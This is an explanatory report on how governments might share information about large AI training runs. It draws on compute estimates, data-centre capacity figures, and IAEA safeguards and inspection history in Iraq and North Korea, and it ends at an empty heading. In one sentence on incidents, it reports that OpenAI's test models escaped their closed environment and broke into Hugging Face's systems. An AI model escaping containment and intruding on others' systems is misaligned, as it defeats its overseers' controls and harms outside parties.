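# International information-sharing agreements on large AI training runs: precedents from nuclear and export-control regimes

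## What a large training run is, and what other governments want to know about it

Under an international information-sharing agreement on AI training runs, governments would tell one another, or an international body, about the largest computations that produce AI models and the sites where they take place. No general agreement exists yet. Some governments collect this information domestically, the United States and China have had a channel for AI incidents since 2026, and researchers have drafted plans for an international register. Most precedents for such an agreement come from older fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement tell each other about exports of arms and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. For decades, Washington and Moscow exchanged data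 on their missiles and warheads. How well any of these precedents fits AI depends first on what information governments could declare about training runs.

### Chips, clusters and runs

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. A training run is the computation that sets them. The developer feeds in text, images or computer code, and software measures the error in the model's predictions, then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. For the largest models, this process repeats for weeks or months. The arithmetic is mostly multiplication and addition, but there is so much of it that developers need AI chips, processors that do thousands of these operations at once. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, but Google, Amazon and Huawei also design AI chips.

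A single chip would take about 25,000 years to complete a large training run, so developers divide the work among tens of thousands of chips. Because the chips must constantly exchange results, they usually sit close together, connected by very fast links. A set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one training run is called a cluster, and the buildings that house clusters are called data centres.

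These buildings are hard to hide because nearly all the electricity that goes into the chips comes out as heat, and removing it takes rows of fans and chillers that a satellite can photograph. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates the size of 99 such sites from satellite pictures, building permits and similar evidence. It measures size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The table gives the five largest of these sites in late 2026 and, for comparison, one of the largest in China, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes.

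| Data centre | Owner | Capacity (H100-equivalents) | Power for computing (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |
| Horinger | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 |

Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity. New Carlisle draws more power than Abilene but has less computing capacity, and Horinger provides less than half as much computing per megawatt as Colossus 2. An analyst who has worked out a site's cooling from satellite images still needs to know which chips it uses to estimate its computing capacity.

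Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the capital cost of that Texas site at $31.2 billion, and dates the opening of its eight buildings from satellite images, a state filing and Oracle's remarks to investors. Epoch AI also judged that a building at Horinger was running, based partly on the coloured smears that spinning fans leave in a satellite image and on the cars parked in front. A site of about a gigawatt takes roughly two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, but some builders are faster. According to the chronology in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceXAI went from clearing land to a first working cluster of 278,000 H100-equivalents in under eight months.

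Even without an agreement, other governments usually get months of warning that a large cluster is coming, but they cannot see from outside what the chips are doing. Developers use the same buildings to run experiments, train models and serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and serving users, and that in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. Knowing who owns the chips also does not establish who is training on them. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene and OpenAI uses them, while Anthropic rents capacity at Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI, a competitor.

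### Measuring a run

The usual measure of a run's size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in it, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). It follows from four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, would perform about 3 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) in a 90-day training run if it averaged 40% of its peak speed. No cluster runs at its peak for long, because chips wait for data from other chips and some of them fail. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million.

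An outsider can estimate the number of chips and their peak speed from the building. Only the developer, and perhaps the data center's owner, knows what share of that speed a run used and how long it lasted. Without those two figures, an outsider cannot distinguish a year of small experiments from one very large run. A declaration would also have to specify the kind of operation it counts, because an H100 chip does about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. Three months on the same chips can therefore give two different totals.

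Public facts allow only a rough estimate of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI called it its largest training run ever and said it used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Texas site. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* identifies the chips as Nvidia Grace Blackwells. Each has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, based on Epoch AI's figures for Abilene. If the run lasted 90 days at 40% of peak performance, it used roughly 8 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic or 1.6 × 10^27 in 8-bit. A run half as long would have used half as much.

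Other estimates are similar. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but that entry seems to predate the big models of 2026. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the formula to a cluster of about 300 megawatts and gets 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos. A reasonable estimate for the largest runs of late 2026 is therefore around 10^27 FLOP, give or take perhaps a factor of two.

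Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Larger clusters can finish a run of a given size sooner, which matters for when developers must report it. The 100,000 chips in the example need about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. Colossus 2 would need two days if a developer could use the whole site for one run at the same efficiency. A notice due within a month of a run's start could then arrive weeks after the run had ended.

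### What compute leaves out

Governments care about training compute because it is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which they cannot measure in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains that developers often discover what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, but know beforehand how much compute they plan to use. Laws therefore set compute thresholds, many of them around 10^26 FLOP, above which a run attracts scrutiny. Belfield acknowledges that this approach assumes more compute will keep reliably producing more capable models, and says the case for it weakens if algorithms improve sharply or if developers learn to spread training across many sites.

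A larger training run does not always produce a better model. Developers now get much of a model's ability from post-training, the further training after the main run, in which a model attempts tasks and software reinforces the successful attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5 was better than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, despite using less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes.

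The newest evidence poses the greatest difficulty for a compute threshold. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) relays a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier, used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. A reply notes that "most" means the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Even if they did, a register that began at 10^26 FLOP would have missed several of the year's leading models. METR, an independent evaluator that examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026, concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had been up to late 2025. According to the account on Globaia, METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

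Computation after training can also add to a model's capability. A developer can let a finished model work longer on each problem, or set many copies to work on it together, and the training total includes none of this computation. A list of large sites would also not be enough to identify the large runs, because one run can be split across sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, and Google did the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect a state that wanted to hide a run to split it up much further, connecting sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each.

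Compute is still useful despite these limits, because the biggest runs need the biggest clusters and compute is the one quantity a developer knows before a run starts. But the limits are a reason for governments to ask for other facts as well.

### Decision-relevant information

Information is decision-relevant if it is specific and timely enough to change what the receiving government does. A declaration that a foreign company will begin a training run next month five times larger than any previous run probably qualifies, because the receiving government still has time to ask for talks or for a chance to test the model. A declaration only that the company is training a new model does not qualify, because every government already assumes this. If the declaration includes the site and the developer's name, the receiving government also knows whom to ask and can check the declaration against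 its own satellite images.

Results of dangerous-capability tests can matter more than any of these. Astra was the first model to reach the level that OpenAI calls "critical" in cybersecurity, which means it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A foreign government that learns this a month before release can use that month to start hardening its hospitals and power grids. Information about incidents loses its value fastest. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anyone running connected systems would have wanted that news within hours.

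For Astra, the size, site, developer, test result and earlier incident all became public eventually, but late. According to Epoch AI, two buildings at Abilene with room for about 100,000 of the right chips were working by late December 2025, so an observer could have known that a run of this size was possible there. Confirmation that one had taken place came only with the launch, eight months later.

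Another government does not need to see a model's weights, algorithms or training data. The weights are the most important to withhold, since whoever copies them has the model without paying for the training. The algorithms would let a rival reach the same ability with less compute. It is mostly easy to separate what a government needs to know from what it does not. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra found and used two previously unknown software flaws during testing, and a government could learn that the model had crossed the threshold without learning what the flaws were. The size of a run is a harder case, because a rival that knows a model's exact compute and exact test scores can work out how efficient the developer's methods are, which is close to a trade secret. Reporting size in broad bands would reveal less and would probably serve most decisions just as well.

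### Sharing, verifying and limiting

Discussions of AI treaties often conflate sharing, verifying and limiting. Sharing means that a developer or state reports a training run, such as one of 3 × 10^26 FLOP at a named site. Verifying means that someone else checks that the report is correct and complete. Limiting means prohibiting runs above a certain size or allowing runs only under certain conditions.

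The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons completely, but it has no formal inspections and relies on voluntary information-sharing. The Soviet Union signed it and ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) treat this case as a warning about self-reporting in *Governing dual-use technologies*. The warning is fair for any agreement that restricts something valuable, but it applies less to an agreement only to share information. A state with no limit to break has less to gain from lying, though it may still want to hide a lead or a weakness.

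The difference also affects how soon governments could start. Scher and Thiergart judge that most technical ways of checking AI computation need years of development, although on-site inspectors could often replace them. Reporting needs no new technology, but the sender must be willing to trust the recipient with the contents.

### Who receives the information

The recipient may be a single rival state, a club of states or an international secretariat, and the case studies by Wasil and colleagues include one of each. Under the START treaties on long-range nuclear arms, the United States and Russia reported directly to each other and settled questions in a confidential joint commission. A two-party agreement would also cover most AI computing capacity, because 72% of the world's capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart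 (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The drawback is that the state with the best use for the information is also the one from which the sender most wants to keep its secrets.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a club whose members each report to all the others and decide by consensus. A club reaches more governments, including those that host data centres or supply chips, but each member will tend to share only what it is willing to let the least trusted member read.

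A secretariat such as the IAEA's has its own staff, who can receive details that no rival government would get, then pass on only a conclusion. It cannot punish anyone. If its inspectors find a state in breach, they report to the agency's board, which can take the matter to the UN Security Council.

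## How states declare nuclear material to the IAEA

The IAEA is the best-known example of a secretariat that receives sensitive declarations from states and checks them. Its task comes mainly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to let the agency check what they do with their nuclear material. The agency calls its system of declarations, accounting and inspections "safeguards". The system operates in 192 states (Madden, *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role*). In 2024, by the IAEA's count, its staff carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

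A state without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material it uses for peaceful purposes. Each state's agreement follows a model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists know by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Its stated objective is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Much of the safeguards system is an attempt to define "timely" and "significant" numerically.

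### One plant's paperwork

A state planning a plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium oxide powder, for example, has to tell the IAEA about it long before any plutonium arrives. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), it must provide preliminary information as soon as it decides to build the plant or authorises someone else to. The state later fills in a questionnaire on the plant's location, purpose, capacity and layout, the route nuclear material will take through it, and how staff will measure that material. Inspectors can then visit to check that the building matches the description.

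The agency uses this design information to divide the plant into material balance areas. A material balance area is a part of the plant where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves, and can measure what is inside when necessary. The fuel plant might have one for the store of incoming powder, another for the production line and another for finished fuel. If one step on the line involves a trade secret, the state can ask for a special area around that step alone, so that inspectors can account for the plutonium at the area's boundary.

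The operator does not report to the IAEA directly. It sends its data to a national authority, which reviews them and reports to the agency, as the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Provision of Information to the IAEA* explains. The main deadlines in the IAEA's model text are these:

| What the state sends | What it contains | When |
|---|---|---|
| Design information | The plant's layout, capacity and measurement procedures | As early as possible before nuclear material enters the plant |
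| Initial report | All nuclear material under the agreement | Within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect |
| Inventory change report | Each receipt, shipment or loss, batch by batch | Within 30 days of the end of the month of the change |
| Material balance report | Opening stock, changes, closing stock and any difference | Within 30 days of the stocktaking |
| Physical inventory listing | Every batch present at the stocktaking | Attached to the material balance report |
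| Export notice | Amount, destination and dates | Normally two weeks before packing begins |
| Special report | A possible loss above an agreed limit, or an unexpected change that makes theft possible | Without delay |

If plutonium arrives on 1 March, the plant adds it to its records and the state includes it in an inventory change report by 30 April. About once a year the operator also does a full stocktaking, measuring all the nuclear material in each area and listing every batch. Inspectors come at the same time or soon afterwards. They compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count and weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples for laboratory analysis. They can also come between stocktakings to check that the material is still there.

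States kept considerable control over inspections when they negotiated the model text. The agency must give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a plutonium plant and a week's notice at most other sites, although it may make some visits unannounced. On routine visits, inspectors may see only the records and agreed points in the plant. A state can reject an individual inspector, and the agency must then propose someone else. If the state refuses repeatedly, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors, the 35 member states that oversee the agency's work.

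The agency can also request a special inspection, with access to more places, when it considers a state's information inadequate. The state must normally consent, but the Board can require it to act at once if the Board decides the matter is "essential and urgent".

### How much material, and how soon

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the IAEA cannot exclude the making of one explosive device. It includes an allowance for material lost during manufacture, so it is larger than the amount in the finished weapon. The agency also estimates a conversion time for each material, which is the time a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA glossary gives these values:

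| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium oxide and other pure compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The conversion times are based on the worst case, in which the state has already built its secret workshops, practised with substitute materials and finished every other part of the bomb.

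The agency's rule of thumb was to detect a diversion in roughly the time a state would need to convert the material for use in a weapon, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Its traditional goals for detection time were therefore one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. The agency may accept longer times in a state that it has concluded has no undeclared material.

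The IAEA has not always met its timeliness and quantity goals. FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, cites the agency's internal results for 2000, when 276 facilities held material that a state could use in a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation. The agency fully met its timeliness goals at 85% of these facilities and its quantity goals at 88%.

The size of a significant quantity is also in dispute. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center paper argues that the official values are about eight times too high, because a competent designer needs much less material, and that the figure for plutonium should be about 1 kg. With lower values, the agency would need far more inspections and much better measurements to meet the same goals, so the official values partly determine how much the system costs.

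An inventory change report can arrive 60 days after the change it describes, but plutonium oxide could be made into weapon parts in three weeks. The agency therefore uses the reports to establish what should be in the plant, and relies on visits, seals and cameras to detect missing material quickly.

Some operators also send the IAEA near-real-time data, often daily, through a secure electronic mailbox. Inspectors can arrive at short notice and check the plant against figures the operator submitted before knowing about the inspection. Mailbox declarations supplement the state's formal reports, but they may be the more useful model for an agreement on training runs, since a large run can end before a monthly report is due.

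### Balancing the books

At the end of each accounting period, the operator compares the amount that should be in a material balance area with the amount that staff have measured there. The difference is the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

Suppose the plant began the year with 200 kg of plutonium, received 50 kg, shipped 40 kg and measured 204 kg at the end:

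(200 + 50 − 40) − 204 = 6 kg

The missing 6 kg is three-quarters of a significant quantity. Whether it should worry anyone depends on how well the plant can measure.

In an area that holds only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the difference between the records and the physical inventory should be zero, and any other result means that someone has made a mistake or removed something. Powders and liquids are harder to account for because some of the material sticks to pipes and filters, and every weighing and laboratory analysis has a small error. For these materials, a difference of exactly zero would be surprising, and the result can even be negative, meaning that the plant measured more material than its records show.

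The IAEA glossary gives the expected measurement uncertainty for each type of plant as a standard deviation. It is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, 1% for reprocessing (the chemical separation of plutonium from spent fuel) and 25% for waste stores. If a plutonium fuel plant should contain 210 kg of plutonium, the standard deviation is about 1 kg. A gap of 6 kg is too large to be ordinary measurement error, so inspectors would want an explanation. The operator might find the missing plutonium in a filter, or discover that a clerk recorded a shipment incorrectly.

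The same method works much less well at a larger plant. If a reprocessing plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it with a standard deviation of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even if nobody took anything, the plant's records and measurements would differ by more than 80 kg in about one year in three. Assuming normally distributed errors, a loss would have to be about 3.3 standard deviations, or roughly 260 kg, for the agency to have a 95% chance of detecting it while accepting a false alarm in one year out of twenty. By the agency's measure, that is enough plutonium for more than 30 weapons.

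More frequent balances help with part of this problem. The same plant handles about 670 kg in one month, so a 1% error is less than 7 kg, not counting the error in measuring plutonium still inside the equipment. A sudden theft of several significant quantities would then stand out. A thief who took 2 kg a month would still be hard to detect, because the monthly errors accumulate. If they all come from one badly calibrated instrument, the uncertainty over a year is 80 kg again.

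The agency therefore adds cameras, seals and its own measuring equipment at such plants. The Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026) described two examples in a June 2026 statement to the Board on the agency's annual safeguards report. Japan and the agency jointly run a laboratory inside the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, and unattended instruments at a nearby plant for making plutonium fuel send their data to the inspectors.

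The limit on inspection effort grows more slowly than the amount of material. For a plutonium plant, the IAEA's model text caps routine inspection at 30 × √E days per year, where E is the plant's stock or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. The cap cannot be lower than 450 days. The small fuel plant would be at that minimum, while the formula gives about 2,700 days for the plant that handles 8 tonnes. The larger plant thus has about 40 times as much plutonium, but its cap is only six times as high.

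### Who sees the data

The IAEA may not publish what it learns under a safeguards agreement or pass it to any other state, organisation or person. Its model text allows two main exceptions. Staff may see the information if their work requires it, and the Board may receive specific details if the agency needs to share them to do its job. The Board can also publish summaries only if the states concerned agree.

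The IAEA must request only the minimum information it needs. A state can keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, where inspectors may read them as often as necessary but may not take copies. The second rule would suit an AI developer, whose main fear is often that documents will leave its premises.

The agency sends most of its reports to the state that supplied the data. According to the IAEA glossary, the state usually receives the results of each inspection within 60 days, and later a statement of how much material was unaccounted for in each area. It also receives a statement twice a year of what its accounting records should contain.

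States learn something about each other's declarations through trade. The agency tries to match every reported export of nuclear material with a reported import, and each quarter it sends states lists of the shipments that do not match. If one country has reported sending plutonium to another that has not reported receiving it, the second country learns of the report. The agency ignores only differences below about 0.002 of a significant quantity, or 16 grams for plutonium.

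Each year the Director General gives the Board the Safeguards Implementation Report, which details the agency's work in the preceding year. Only part of the report is made public, and that part consists mostly of conclusions. At the June 2026 meeting, Japan supported only its "partial release". The most favourable conclusion is the "broader conclusion", which means that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful use. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency reached it for 75 states in the latest report and was still working towards it for another 63 that had accepted the necessary agreements. The agency no longer draws any conclusion for some states with very little nuclear material and an outdated agreement (IAEA, 2025).

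Other governments learn much more when a state stops cooperating. The IAEA marked its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) "For official use only" and sent it to the Board and the UN Security Council, but it is now public on the website Iran Watch. A later report by the IAEA (2026) describes letters between the agency and Iran, including one from January 2026 in which the agency warned that without declarations and access it would be unable to conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material.

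Under the model text, the Board can report a state to the Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place, even without proof that the state has diverted anything. A state therefore cannot protect itself by withholding evidence. Without a similar rule in an AI agreement, a developer's government would have good reason to disclose as little as possible.

Governments that want the underlying data usually have to get them another way. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission prepares reports on transfers of nuclear material for several other governments under bilateral agreements, as well as for the IAEA.

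Strict confidentiality makes states more willing to declare, but it also makes their declarations less useful to anyone else. A yearly statement that a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use is reassuring. The AI equivalent would be a yearly statement that a country had declared all its large training runs. Other governments would not learn from it that a particular run was about to start, or that a model had just passed a dangerous-capability threshold. An AI secretariat would need permission to pass on a few such facts quickly, and states would have to agree in advance which ones.

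### Comparing three streams of information

A state's declaration is of little use if the IAEA has no other information to check it against. The IAEA glossary divides the agency's information into three categories. The first is what the state itself provides, in required reports or voluntarily. The second comes from the agency's own work, such as inspections, samples and the analysis of material balances. The third is everything else, including news reports, scientific papers, patents, trade statistics, satellite images and information that one government supplies about another. The great majority of the information falls into the first two categories.

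For each state, a group of analysts compares these streams throughout the year. Some comparisons are arithmetic, like the one between exports and imports. Others need technical judgement. For example, analysts can use an operator's records of how much heat a reactor has produced to estimate how much plutonium the spent fuel should contain. They can also compare a satellite image of a new building with the site description that the Additional Protocol requires from states that have accepted it.

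When two sources disagree, the agency asks the state to explain. If the state does not answer, the agency may classify the discrepancy as an anomaly, a category that also includes refusing inspectors access and tampering with their equipment. Separate internal committees review each group's findings before the agency reaches a conclusion about the state.

The comparison makes lying harder because a false figure has to agree with many others. A state that wanted to hide a shipment of plutonium would have to alter the plant's records and its own reports, hope that the other country made a matching omission, and make sure the closing stock still looked right to an inspector. The comparison works best for material already in the accounts, because a state that builds a separate, secret plant has far fewer figures to reconcile.

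### Which tools might work for AI

According to Lawfare, OpenAI head Sam Altman and others have suggested the IAEA as a model for an international AI institution. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the agency's tools one by one, without taking a position on whether to create an "IAEA for AI".

Krawec sorted the tools into the three streams, described how the IAEA uses each one, and looked for equivalents in the development of AI models and in computing. The study then considers how difficult each equivalent would be technically, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who might be willing to adopt it, and whether it could be ready within a year. The ratings are Krawec's own judgements and concern only how easy a tool would be to introduce. A tool can therefore score highly without revealing much. The main text discusses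 three tools in detail:

| IAEA tool | Krawec's AI equivalent | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | A public database of model releases, research papers, patents, company statements and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | Developers publish extra information on compute, incidents, audits and safety tests | Medium |
| Physical inventory listing | Data centres send a confidential list of their hardware to a central authority | Low |

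The IAEA's open-source database collects material from the web twice a day, using keywords related to nuclear technology. Software labels each item by country and facility and estimates how relevant it is. Analysts then confirm or discard the items for the countries they cover, which takes each analyst five minutes to an hour a day. Krawec rates a similar database for AI highly because independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

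This is the most convincing of the three proposals, and part of it already exists in Epoch AI's estimates of data centres. But the IAEA uses its database mainly to check states' declarations. Without declarations, an AI database would list clusters but contain little about the training runs on them. It would still be worth building, because whoever later received declarations would need something to check them against.

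The comparison with AI is weaker for voluntary reporting. Under the IAEA's voluntary scheme, states send the agency extra information, such as trade in uranium ore concentrate or transactions too small for the compulsory reports, and some report more often than they must. Krawec compares this with the system cards that AI developers publish about new models, and suggests that developers could add incident reports and safety test results. The threat of legislation might persuade them to.

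A state that volunteers information to the IAEA gives it in confidence to an organisation that already has the state's compulsory declarations and can send inspectors. A company's system card is public, so competitors can read it, and the company has good reason to leave out the details that another government would most want. No outside body routinely holds the records needed to check what the company does publish. Better system cards would still be useful, but an arrangement closer to the IAEA's would have developers report privately to an authority that could compare their statements with other evidence.

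The hardware list has the lowest rating because Krawec assumes it would require an international body with the power to demand it. That seems too pessimistic, since operators in the nuclear system report to their own governments first. A government could require the same list from its data centres under domestic law and decide later whether to share it, or a summary, with anyone else.

The proposed list is also longer than necessary. It includes processors, circuit boards, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems, whereas the IAEA is allowed to ask only for the minimum information it needs. For most purposes, the number and type of AI chips and how they are connected would probably be enough. Scher and Thiergart likewise treat tracking AI chips as crucial because AI development depends on them.

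Chips are easier to count than plutonium powder because they are separate items, so the records should match the stock exactly, however large the site is. Their use is harder to track, because a list of chips does not show what anyone has done with them. Diverting plutonium reduces the stock, whereas a developer can carry out an undeclared training run and still have all the same chips afterwards. A hardware list could therefore support a register of clusters, but not of training runs.

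A reactor's operating record is the closest nuclear equivalent to a data centre's logs of a training run. The IAEA uses a reactor's heat output to estimate how much plutonium the reactor has made. Logs of how many chips a job used, at what utilisation and for how long would similarly give the training compute.

The nuclear model also has a political limit, because comprehensive agreements apply to states that have given up nuclear weapons. The United States, China and the three other nuclear powers that the treaty recognises have voluntary agreements, under which the IAEA applies safeguards only at selected facilities. These states can withdraw material from safeguards if their agreement permits it, according to the agency's conclusions quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Under an AI agreement based on INFCIRC/153, the United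 States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing capacity, would have to accept more scrutiny of their data centres than they have accepted of their nuclear plants.

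## Undeclared nuclear sites in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Nuclear accounting can establish that declared material is still where it should be, but not that a state has declared everything. Comprehensive safeguards agreements cover hidden material too, but for about two decades IAEA inspectors rarely looked beyond declared plants. Iraq, North Korea and Iran each kept something out of their declarations, and the agency found out in quite different ways.

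### Iraq

Iraq ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in October 1969, and inspectors regularly checked the fuel of its research reactors. In 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up all work on nuclear weapons and allowed the IAEA to search anywhere in the country, which an ordinary safeguards agreement does not. The IAEA set up an Action Team to carry out the searches.

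According to a 1992 IAEA article, one of the team's first jobs was to find the highly enriched fuel from two research reactors. The fuel had been under safeguards before the war, but Iraq might since have hidden it. The team also looked for a suspected enrichment plant that used centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate uranium-235 from heavier uranium. For years the press had speculated about secret work. National governments held what little other information there was, and they now gave the team "sanitized versions" of it.

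The inspectors' major discovery in the following weeks was an enrichment method that almost nobody had been looking for. Electromagnetic isotope separation uses a magnet to bend a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones curve more sharply and land in a different place. The United States used this method during the Second World War and then dropped it, and the technical details had been public for decades. According to the Middle East Policy Council, intelligence agencies assumed they would notice such a large and power-hungry plant very early, and neither Washington nor Moscow believed that anyone would choose such outdated technology.

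Overhead images from member states led the inspectors to an army barracks where Iraq had put equipment from its enrichment site at Tarmiya. According to a 1991 IAEA report, Iraqi staff removed the equipment even though the chief inspector had ordered them to leave everything in place. Photographs of the removal strengthened the inspectors' suspicions. A high-level delegation that included Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, arrived on 29 June 1991, and Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme on 7 July.

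Iraq did not admit to everything. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it maintained until 21 October that its Al Atheer site was a centre for producing materials, then conceded that it had also built the site to work on weapons. Much of the information on centrifuges and on the explosive part of the bomb came only after August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, left the country. Inspectors therefore needed more than four years to get a reasonably full picture, even with almost unlimited rights of access.

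Iraq expected to produce large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s, according to a history on exportcontrols.info by a former member of the inspection teams. Without the Gulf War, ordinary safeguards might well have missed the programme until Iraq had enough for a weapon, because the secret plants had never been in the nuclear material accounts. An AI register that checked only declared clusters would miss undeclared ones in the same way.

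### North Korea

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. On 4 May, North Korea sent the agency its initial report, which listed a nearly finished reprocessing plant at Nyongbyon. It said the plant had run only once, in 1990, when staff separated a small quantity of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the liquid waste. The mix of plutonium isotopes in each depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same reprocessing run should match each other and the reactor's operating history. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), inconsistencies began to appear in July 1992, and the samples matched neither each other nor the operating history. In a briefing to the Security Council, published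 by the IAEA (1993), Blix compared the plutonium and waste to two gloves from different pairs. North Korea had apparently run the plant several times, so there had to be more plutonium and waste somewhere. Inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

The agency concentrated on the waste because it is much harder to hide than the plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix estimated that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. The waste from one significant quantity, 8 kg, would fill more than half an Olympic swimming pool.

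The United States then provided information on sites that looked like waste stores, although Blix identified the source to the Security Council only as "a third party". In September 1992 North Korea let agency officials visit two places. One had nothing to do with nuclear work, and the agency dropped it. At the other, officials saw a one-storey building containing some military equipment. Satellite pictures from different stages of its construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. Pictures taken that autumn showed North Korea covering a second suspected waste site with earth, erasing the road to it and planting trees.

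Blix first asked informally for another visit and for samples. When that failed, he requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. The agency had never before tried to use this power at an undeclared site. North Korea replied that both sites were military and objected that the agency was relying on information from a third party.

The Board of Governors viewed the satellite images in a closed meeting and declared access "essential and urgent" on 25 February. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

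Within about two months of their first visit, inspectors caught a false declaration using only chemistry and the state's own figures. But nine months passed between the first inconsistencies and the report to the Security Council, and the agency never got its samples from the two sites. It has since been very reluctant to demand special inspections.

The obvious AI counterpart to the two gloves is a comparison between a declared training run and the resulting model. If a company declared a run of 10^25 FLOP and then released a model as capable as those trained with a hundred times more compute, somebody should ask why. The inference would be much weaker than in chemistry, though, because better algorithms or more post-training could also explain the gap.

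### What the Additional Protocol added

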